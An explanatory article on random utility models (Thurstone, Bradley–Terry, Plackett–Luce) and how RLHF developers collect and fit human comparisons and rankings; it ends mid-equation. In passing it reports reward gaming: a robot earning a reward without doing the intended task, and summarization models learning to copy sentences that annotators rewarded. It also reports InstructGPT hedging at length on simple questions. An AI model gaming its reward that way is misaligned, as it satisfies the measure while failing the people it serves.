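# Random utility models and human rankings in the alignment of language models

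## What a random utility model is and why language model training uses one

A random utility model is a statistical model of choice that gives each option a fixed utility, adds random noise, and assumes the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Psychologists devised the first such models in the 1920s to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Economists later used them to forecast how people would travel to work. AI developers now use them to turn human judgments about text into a number that a computer can maximize.

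A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text (the prompt) and assigns probabilities to possible continuations. Sampling from those probabilities several times gives different answers to the same prompt, called candidate outputs. Annotators judge which of two candidate outputs is better (a comparison) or order three or more from best to worst (a ranking). A random utility model converts these judgments into a score for each answer, and the developers then adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one of the main techniques of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

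### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error, using a reward, which is a number that measures how well each attempt went. The rules of a video game can supply that number, but nothing supplies it for most questions that people ask a language model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. Another suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. Almost any reader can tell which answer is better, but nobody has a formula that correctly ranks every pair of answers to every prompt.

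*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with robots. An engineer who wants a robot to scramble an egg could write a simple reward based on its sensors, but the robot will often find a way to earn that reward without doing what the engineer wanted. The engineer could demonstrate the task instead, but that fails when people can recognize good behavior without being able to produce it, as with a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human's.

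Developers of language models usually begin by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which are answers that people have written. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write that it is limited because good written answers are expensive and because qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct response. They add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

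Annotators could also grade each answer on a scale. In a footnote to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report, without figures, that people in early experiments had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such numbers in tests on synthetic tasks. Christiano and colleagues make the more limited claim that people found comparisons easier "in some domains". The case for comparisons over grades seems plausible, but in these two founding papers it rests more on the researchers' experience than on a controlled test with annotators.

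A comparison shows which answer won but not by how much. A random utility model estimates that margin.

### The definition

Write $r(x, y)$ for the utility of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. When an annotator reads the answer, the model assumes that the annotator perceives

$$U(x, y) = r(x, y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random draw, fresh for each answer. The annotator picks the answer with the highest $U$. Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course slides, points out that "utility" in the literature on choice and "reward" in reinforcement learning are names for the same quantity.

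The noise makes it possible to estimate the gap in utility between two answers from how often annotators choose each one. If annotators always chose the answer with the higher $r$, a hundred comparisons of the same two answers would split 100 to 0 whether the gap was small or large, and the data would give only their order. With noise, two answers of nearly equal utility split the votes almost evenly, and the split becomes more lopsided as the gap grows.

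### From handwriting samples to train passengers

This idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the observation that one person comparing the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and he defined his scale so that these variations follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The proportion of judgments in favor of one specimen then determines its distance from the other on the scale. In his simplest case, where every specimen's impressions have the same spread, the distance is that spread times the square root of two, times the value below which the observed proportion of a standard normal distribution lies.

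The method required neither a physical quantity to measure nor right answers, so it suited handwriting, children's drawings and opinions on public issues as well as weights. Thurstone's companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, explains that the proportions in the law are of similar judgments, not correct ones, because there is no objective test of correctness for qualities that can't be measured physically.

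The formula that language model developers use has a separate origin. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo first wrote it down in 1928 in work on chess, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Each option $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and it beats option $j$ with probability

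$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later survey, names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main areas of use for paired comparisons.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same expression from an assumption that statisticians call Luce's Choice Axiom. Under the axiom, the odds between two options stay the same when other options join or leave the set, a property economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. The axiom extends the ratio of strengths to sets of any size and does not involve noise. Block and Marschak connected Luce's work to random utility models in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a 1959 discussion paper published in 1960. According to McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), they proved that every model of Luce's kind can be derived from some random utility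 model, but their proof did not show what noise that model needs. The psychologist Anthony Marley later supplied a constructive proof.

The economist Daniel McFadden took the last step in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated in 1972 and published in 1974. He showed that if the noise is independent across options and always has the same distribution, only one distribution produces Luce's formula. McFadden called it the Weibull distribution, but statisticians now call it the Gumbel distribution and use "Weibull" for a different one.

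McFadden also calculated utility from an option's measured attributes, such as the walk to a bus stop or the waiting time, instead of assigning each option a separate number. This made it possible to forecast choices involving options nobody had yet chosen. In Access Magazine, he recalls a test on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) in California before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of all trips to work. His group forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that the group was partly "right for the wrong reasons", since it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus.

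Language model training relies on the same method. A chess player's rating comes from many games, but a newly generated answer has usually never been compared with another, so its score has to be predicted from its text. The BART case is encouraging for this kind of forecast, but it also gives reason for caution, because the total can be accurate even when the estimated utilities of the attributes that make it up are wrong.

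### How Gumbel noise produces the formula

The Gumbel distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a standard Gumbel draw falls at or below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. The derivation for a pair, which Hamilton and colleagues set out in slightly more general form, takes four steps.

1. Adding a utility $r_i$ to the noise shifts the curve to the right. With the shorthand $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$, the probability that $U_i$ falls at or below $t$ is $\exp(-\pi_i e^{-t})$.

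2. Suppose that $U_1$ lands at exactly $t$. The density for this is the derivative of the expression in step 1, namely $\pi_1 e^{-t}\exp(-\pi_1 e^{-t})$. Option 1 then wins if $U_2$ falls below $t$, which has probability $\exp(-\pi_2 e^{-t})$.

3. The two draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add. The product is $\pi_1 e^{-t}\exp(-(\pi_1+\pi_2)e^{-t})$.

4. Integrating over all values of $t$ gives the total probability that option 1 wins. If the factor in front were $\pi_1+\pi_2$ instead of $\pi_1$, the product would be the density of another Gumbel variable and would integrate to 1. It therefore integrates to $\pi_1/(\pi_1+\pi_2)$.

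Replacing each $\pi$ with $e^{r}$ and dividing through gives the form that appears in most papers on language models:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in utility. This is the Bradley–Terry model.

Nothing in the argument depends on there being only two options. With more, step 2 has one extra factor for each additional rival, the exponents again add, and the probability of choosing option $i$ from the whole set is

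$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

which machine learning researchers call the softmax. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining option.

If three answers have utilities 2, 1 and 0, the first beats the second with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. The second beats the third equally often because the utility gap is the same. The first beats the third with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. If an annotator sees all three at once and picks the best, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

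Utilities of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same percentages. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can identify only differences in reward, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself and developers have to set the zero point by convention. The unit is also conventional, since it comes from the assumed spread of the noise, which makes a gap of 1 correspond to a 73% win rate.

The choice of Gumbel noise over Thurstone's normal noise seems to be mostly for convenience. Hamilton and colleagues describe a justification from the 1960s that treats a perception as the combined result of many small stimuli. If the perception follows their average, the noise is normal in the limit, and if it follows the strongest of them, the noise is typically Gumbel. It is hard to say which better describes someone reading two paragraphs of text, but the choice hardly matters for pairs. Normal noise with the same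 variance would change the example's 73% and 88% to 71% and 86%, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice. Gumbel noise has an advantage for larger sets because its probabilities have a simple formula, whereas McFadden noted in 1976 that the probabilities under normal noise were impractical to compute by the standard methods for more than four options.

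Both versions imply that mistakes disappear as the gap widens. With a gap of 5, the worse answer wins fewer than one comparison in a hundred under the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their annotators, who could presumably slip on an easy case as well as a hard one, so they assumed a 10% chance that the annotator responds at random. Under that assumption, the better answer wins no more than 95% of comparisons, however wide the gap.

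### Two readings of the noise

The noise term has two interpretations, both of which Thurstone described. In his Case I, a single observer judges the same pair many times and does not always choose the same answer. In his Case II, each member of a group judges the pair once, and the judgments vary between people. In the example above, "73%" could mean that a typical annotator would choose the first answer 73 times out of 100. It could also mean that 73 annotators in 100 prefer the first answer and would choose it every time, while the other 27 would always choose the second.

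McFadden called the two readings "formally equivalent". They give the same choice probabilities and therefore the same likelihood, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model to single judgments produces the same utilities under either. A good fit is therefore no evidence for one reading over the other. Telling them apart requires data in which the same people judge the same pairs more than once and each judgment is linked to the person who gave it.

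The equivalence appealed to McFadden because the second reading let him keep economic theory's assumption that individuals choose consistently while still explaining why a population's choices look random. Thurstone was more cautious about moving from one observer to many. He thought the step was probably safe for judgments of lifted weights but was less certain about handwriting. He accepted it for practical purposes, provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of a specimen.

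If the 27% are slips, the utility estimates what annotators really think, and more data will improve the estimate. But if they are the settled views of a minority, the utility summarizes a divided group, and more data will only measure the division more precisely. Koyejo observes that most machine learning applications pool different people's judgments into one model.

There is some reason to think that annotators would disagree even if they all wanted the same thing. Ziegler and colleagues had several of their own authors pick the best of four outputs, in tasks that the authors had designed and understood in much the same way. They agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from answers that are too close to call, though the 60% figure doesn't measure how much.

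### From judgments to a trained model

Developers start with a language model that has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, sample several answers to each of many prompts, and have annotators compare or rank the answers. They then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They choose its parameters to make the annotators' judgments as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce formula. Finally, they train the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers, to produce answers with high scores. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from the model it started as, discourages answers unlike any the annotators judged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer alternative, fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model.

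Christiano and colleagues established the core of this sequence in 2017, using video clips instead of text. Annotators watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. The reward model scored each moment, and the sum of a clip's scores served as its utility in the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Annotators gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. No one had written a reward for a backflip, and it is not clear how one would. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human preferences, but in much simpler settings.

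Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Annotators chose the best of four continuations, so the researchers could train the reward model directly with the softmax formula. They also added the KL penalty. After training with only 5,000 such choices, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% of the time when it was vivid physical description. For summarization the researchers used 60,000 choices, and the models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Annotators still rated these summaries highly, even above reference summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

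## Collecting rankings of candidate outputs

In the 2019 summarization experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, annotators rewarded copied sentences and the model learned to copy. In OpenAI's next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues treated this as a problem with how the earlier team had collected judgments. They gave their annotators detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the annotators' choices against their own. On one subset of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

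Three later collections extended the method from summaries to general requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the data behind InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, covers the largest of the four collections, counting the earlier one for summaries. Developers still face the same choices that these projects did.

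| Collection | Source of prompts | What annotators did | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit posts | Compared two summaries on a 9-point confidence scale | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly OpenAI's customers | Ranked 4 to 9 outputs | 33,207 training prompts |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers' conversations | Chose between two responses at each turn | 122,387 comparisons for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness, by Meta's count |
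| *Llama 2* | Annotators | Chose between two responses and rated the strength of the preference | 1,418,091 comparisons |

### Prompts and candidates

Stiennon and colleagues started from 123,169 Reddit posts on topics that general readers could follow. For InstructGPT, about 80% of the ranked training prompts came from customers using a test page for OpenAI's models, with at most 200 from any one user. Annotators wrote the rest, which OpenAI needed at the start because people rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions. Requests to generate text made up 46% of the prompts and brainstorming another 11%.

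Anthropic and Meta had annotators write the prompts themselves, so the annotators knew what they wanted from each one. With a customer's prompt, the annotator has to guess what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. But people paid to think up prompts may not ask what customers would ask, and they have no stake in the answer.

The language of the prompts matters too. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. A more recent open dataset of human annotations, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), covers diverse tasks and languages.

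Candidates have to differ enough for an annotator to judge between them. *Llama 2* describes sampling the two responses from different variants of the model and varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The summarization project used a wider mix of sources. In 12,779 of its comparisons, annotators saw a summary by the post's author paired with one from an early supervised model, and in another 11,346 both summaries came from that model. Stiennon and colleagues admit that they had no systematic plan and chose whatever seemed best at the time. Candidates can also come from unrelated models. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4 name different presidents of South Africa.

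Candidate outputs are easier to compare when they vary more. In the summarization project, agreement between annotators and researchers was about 65% when the least proficient annotators judged the hardest pairs, which were two highly random samples from one model already trained with reinforcement learning. It was about 85% when the most proficient annotators compared a sample from a supervised model with a human summary. Easy pairs therefore give more reliable labels, but they provide little information about the finer distinctions that a good model still has to learn. Choosing the most informative pairs is a separate statistical problem.

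Candidates also go out of date as the policy improves, because it produces answers unlike those that annotators judged earlier, and the reward model's accuracy on the new answers can fall quickly. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest models to generate the responses. Anthropic gathered its data in three tranches, the first from its initial models, the second from models whose outputs an early reward model had filtered, and the third from models that it retrained roughly every week.

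### Annotators and how often they agree

Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they completed. New annotators went through paid training in which they learned, immediately after some comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement, and later fired the weakest performers.

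OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, using a screening test to find people who noticed harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. For the flagging and ranking tasks, the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels. In a voluntary survey that 19 of the contractors answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data.

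If annotators get and keep the job by agreeing with the researchers, their judgments are partly the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns the preferences of both the annotators and the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room. High agreement in such a team shows that people can apply a shared standard, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders would accept that standard.

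Agreement between annotators is moderate. In the summarization project's training data, annotators chose the same summary 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, with a margin of 1.5 points. A second group of contractors, hired by OpenAI from the same companies but without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The screening evidently wasn't necessary for this level of agreement, although it may have served its other purpose of finding people who notice harmful text. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's annotators agreed more often when the two responses were more distinct.

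These rates cannot be compared directly with the 60% agreement that Ziegler and colleagues found among themselves, because choosing one output from four makes chance agreement less likely.

### What the instructions decide

Before comparing two summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' annotators had to write what they thought each one meant, without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would have missed. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in decreasing order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style.

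One comparison that Stiennon and colleagues picked out as difficult shows how much this order can matter. A woman who had grown up without her mother wrote that she was having trouble with her bridal party and dreaded shopping for a wedding dress, because she might break down in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentioned both problems but said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't explicitly said. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which the researchers considered accurate but said missed the essence of the post. Annotators chose the first summary by four votes to three, so the result would have been reversed if instructions that put accuracy first had changed a single vote.

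The InstructGPT project told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking outputs for training, but usually to reverse that order when judging the finished models. The evaluation guidelines allowed an exception if one output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice.

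Suppose a customer asks for an advertisement saying that an herbal tea cures colds. One output is a lively advertisement that makes the claim, and the other is a duller one that calls the tea soothing. An annotator should rank the lively one first under the training instructions and the duller one first under the evaluation instructions, and neither ranking would be a mistake. A random utility model would give the lively advertisement the higher utility in the first case and the lower in the second, even though the annotator's opinion of the two texts had not changed.

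Ouyang and colleagues explain that they evaluated for truthfulness and harmlessness because "this is what we really care about". Putting those qualities first in training would have required difficult decisions, such as when the model should refuse a request, and they left these to later work. The reward model therefore learned from rankings that didn't put first what its developers cared about most. InstructGPT also sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. They suspect this happened because they had asked annotators to reward humility about what one knows. This seems plausible, though they didn't test it by changing the instruction.

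Anthropic's instructions were less detailed. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but split the two into separate tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. Choosing the more harmful response allowed them to explore bad behavior thoroughly, but it also tended to make the conversations worse as they went on, which the researchers thought was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior.

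Splitting the tasks means annotators don't have to weigh the two qualities against each other, but the conflict remains in the data. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, so the rankings from the two tasks often favored opposite kinds of output. The developers then had to choose the balance between the qualities themselves when they decided how to mix the data.

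Meta also separated helpfulness from safety, with different guidelines and a reward model for each. In its example, directions for making a bomb could count as helpful in one task and unsafe in the other. Meta left out of the safety data every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. *Llama 2* gives the reason that people will prefer safer responses, but in each excluded case an annotator had preferred the unsafe one. The rule may be sensible for a public chatbot, but it is the developer's rule, and the resulting scores can't serve as evidence that people prefer safe answers.

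### Pairs, ratings and rankings

A comparison of two outputs is the simplest format. Meta chose it mainly because it allowed the greatest diversity of prompts.

Since a bare comparison doesn't record the size of a preference, annotators can add a rating. Meta's annotators chose from four levels: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. Annotators in the summarization project used a 9-point scale to rate how confident they were that one summary was better. Someone can be quite certain that an answer is slightly better, so ratings from the two scales are not interchangeable.

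The ratings do seem to be informative. On comparisons held out from training, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice 81% of the time when the annotator had rated it significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the annotator had rated it negligibly better or was unsure. Meta used the ratings in training to push the scores of clearly different responses further apart.

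Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, object that explicit ratings take extra effort and that people find it hard to judge the strength of their own preferences. They propose inferring strength from signals such as response time, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. Because people read at different speeds, the method orders response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. In tests on synthetic data, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same performance. The response times in those tests were simulated, so the results show how much the method helps if response times behave as assumed. They don't show whether real annotators' response times behave that way.

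When annotators choose only the best of several outputs, as in the 2019 experiments, they make one decision and leave the other outputs unordered. A full ranking orders them all. Ouyang and colleagues used full rankings to collect comparisons faster. Their annotators first scored each output's quality from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as invented facts, then ranked the outputs from best to worst.

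Long rankings of similar answers may be hard to reproduce. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4, rather than people, rank sets of seven answers five times each, and only 8.4% of the top answers came first every time.

Some developers now combine formats. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pairs of responses with a four-level rating of preference strength and, for part of the data, rankings of three, with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third.

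### How much information a ranking contains

A ranking of six outputs shows which output the annotator prefers in each of the $6 \times 5 / 2 = 15$ pairs, but these preferences are not independent. If the annotator places A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so comparing A and C adds no information. Fifteen independent choices would have $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible results, while six outputs can be ranked in only $6! = 720$ ways.

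Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely possibilities gives $\log_2 N$ bits, so a ranking of six gives at most

$$\log_2 720 \approx 9.5 \text{ bits}.$$

The same calculation covers the other formats.

| Format | Possible results | Pairs it implies | Maximum bits |
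|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| One pair with a four-level rating | 8 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Ranking of 4 | 24 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Best of 6 | 6 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Ranking of 6 | 720 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Ranking of 9 | 362,880 | 36 | 18.5 |

These are upper limits, and actual judgments fall short of them. If one of the six outputs is gibberish and everyone puts it last, only the order of the other five is in doubt, and the maximum drops to 6.9 bits. (An annotator who may also declare ties has 4,683 possible results, which raises the limit for six outputs to about 12.2 bits.)

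Errors are also correlated across the pairs within a ranking. When ranking six outputs, an annotator who misreads the prompt may get all fifteen pairs wrong, and one who mistakenly moves the worst output to the top reverses five of them. Fifteen separate comparisons, each by a different person on a different prompt, would not have errors linked in this way.

InstructGPT's developers ran into the problem. Their 33,207 training prompts, with 4 to 9 outputs each, imply between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset as if each were a separate observation, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, matching the training comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together during training. Counting pairs is therefore a poor way to compare the size of a collection of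 rankings with one of single comparisons, such as Meta's.

Ranking still makes good use of an annotator's reading time. Someone who reads and ranks six answers to one prompt gives up to 9.5 bits of information, whereas someone who compares six answers in three pairs gives up to 3 bits but can cover three different prompts. Which format is better depends on whether the developer needs more judgments about each prompt or a greater variety of prompts, and on how much harder it is to keep six answers in mind than two.

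### Ties and disagreements

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that each option wins but doesn't allow for ties. Developers have mostly dealt with this by removing ties from the data. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to mark outputs of similar quality as tied, then dropped those pairs before training. Anthropic left out both ties and the weakest preferences. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use such data, quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that they otherwise ignored the strength of a preference and weighted the remaining comparisons equally. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on responses that annotators had rated "better" or "significantly better" than the alternative.

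A tie is evidence that two utilities are close, and dropping it discards that evidence. In a similar test on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence comparisons improved the reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the annotators with the worst agreement rates did not help either. These results give some reason to doubt that filtering is harmless, though the later policies may have been reasonable, because the loss matters less in larger collections and two near-identical answers probably teach a model little.

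Most disagreements between annotators go unrecorded because usually only one person judges each comparison. In the summarization project, 10% to 20% of an annotator's questions came from a pool that others also answered. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money, and they note that with repeated labels they could have identified where annotators disagree and where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them.

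Researchers on the summarization project agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons with one another. Some of that increase must come from catching errors, such as a false detail in a summary that one reader had overlooked, and this would remove noise from the utilities. But some may come from people deferring to one another on matters of taste, which would hide a real difference between annotators.

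### Paid annotators and ordinary users

People also compare answers without being hired to do so. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors chat with two language models and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The visitors bring their own questions, so they know what they wanted, and they outnumber the 20 or so crowdworkers who supplied most of Anthropic's data by thousands to one. But they are self-selected and untrained, and because most of them ask something new, it is hard to measure how often two visitors would agree. The site exists to evaluate models, although its votes have the same form as paid comparisons.

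Votes on forums are a more indirect source. Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes to indicate preference. Meta's training data included over a million comparisons from StackExchange. Those voters were judging posts for their own communities, without following a developer's guidelines.

InstructGPT fell in between, since most of its prompts came from customers and all of its rankings came from contractors. Asking the customers to rank the outputs would have removed the guesswork about what they meant, but the rankings would also have reflected their other interests. For example, Ouyang and colleagues write that a business customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

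Feedback in a chat product is often a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. The user usually hasn't seen another answer to the same prompt, so the click grades that answer without comparing it to an alternative. The Bradley–Terry model can't use these grades directly because it models pairwise comparisons.

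## Turning a ranking into a likelihood

Fitting a random utility model means maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability of the annotators' judgments viewed as a function of the utilities. For a single comparison, the Bradley–Terry formula gives this likelihood. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two options for a ranking. Developers can apply the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking, or break it into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry model to each pair.

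### Applying Plackett–Luce to the whole ranking

Because the Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining answer, the probability of the ranking is a product of softmax formulas, one for each choice. For $K$ answers numbered from best to worst, with $\succ$ meaning "ranks above",

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}.$$

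With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With three answers A, B and C, whose utilities are 2, 1 and 0, A is the first pick with probability 0.665. B then beats C with probability 0.731, which leaves C last. The correct order, A, B, C, therefore has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$.

The formula also holds if annotators perceive each answer once, with Gumbel noise, and sort the answers by total utility. Every order then has the same probability as if they had repeatedly chosen the best remaining answer.

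The formula also covers incomplete rankings. If an annotator orders only the best two of nine answers, the product stops after two factors. If the annotator names only the best, the product has a single factor, the softmax. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) calls these single picks "choice-one" observations. According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), finding the best-fitting utilities is a convex problem for pairs, single picks and full rankings, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The problem is convex when each option has its own utility, but generally not when a neural network computes the utilities from text.

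### Breaking the ranking into pairs

An alternative is to multiply the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the pairs that the ranking implies. For the order A, B, C this gives $0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.881 = 0.471$, which is close to the Plackett–Luce probability of 0.486. Over all six orders, however, these products sum to 0.873, while the Plackett–Luce probabilities sum to 1.

| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Product of the pair probabilities |
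|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Total before rounding | 1.000 | 0.873 |

An annotator who ranks three answers must produce one of these six orders, so the probabilities of the orders should add up to 1. The products add up to only 0.873 because multiplying the pair probabilities treats the pairs as separate comparisons, which can come out in a circle. The missing 0.127 is the probability of the two circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. No ranking can produce these results, so the products are not true probabilities over rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes breaking a ranking into pairs as losing its joint structure.

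Dividing each product by the total would give a proper distribution, but it would differ from Plackett–Luce, and the correct order would have probability 0.540. The total also depends on the utilities (it is 0.75 when all three are equal), so it can't be dropped as a constant when fitting them.

The pairs still give usable estimates. Under the Plackett–Luce model, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In the table, for example, the three rankings with A above B have a total Plackett–Luce probability of 0.731. Each factor in the product is therefore correct, and only the assumption of independence is wrong. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods converge to the true utilities as rankings accumulate, and that the full Plackett–Luce likelihood has the smaller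 variance in large samples. They assumed that the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text.

The difference in efficiency is modest. When all the answers have equal utility, a direct calculation shows that breaking rankings of four into pairs requires about 6% more rankings for the same precision, and breaking rankings of nine into pairs requires about 14% more.

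InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when its developers shuffled the pairs, so they put all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch, the group of examples that a network processes before each adjustment. Each output in a ranking of $K$ appears in $K-1$ correlated pairs. If $K$ is 9 and the pairs are shuffled, the network may adjust itself to the same text up to eight times in one pass through the data. With all the pairs in one batch, it makes a single adjustment that reflects the whole ranking. It also scores each output only once, so nine outputs need 9 evaluations instead of the 36 the developers counted for separate pairs.

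The formula also averages over the pairs in a ranking, so a ranking of nine outputs, with 36 pairs, counts no more than a ranking of four, with 6. Batching controls how the network learns from correlated pairs, but the likelihood is still the product of pair probabilities, not the Plackett–Luce formula.

### Luce's independence condition

The Plackett–Luce model depends on Luce's independence condition, the assumption about odds from which Luce derived his formula. If $P(i \mid S)$ is the probability of choosing $i$ from a set $S$, the condition is

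$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = \frac{P(i \mid T)}{P(j \mid T)}$$

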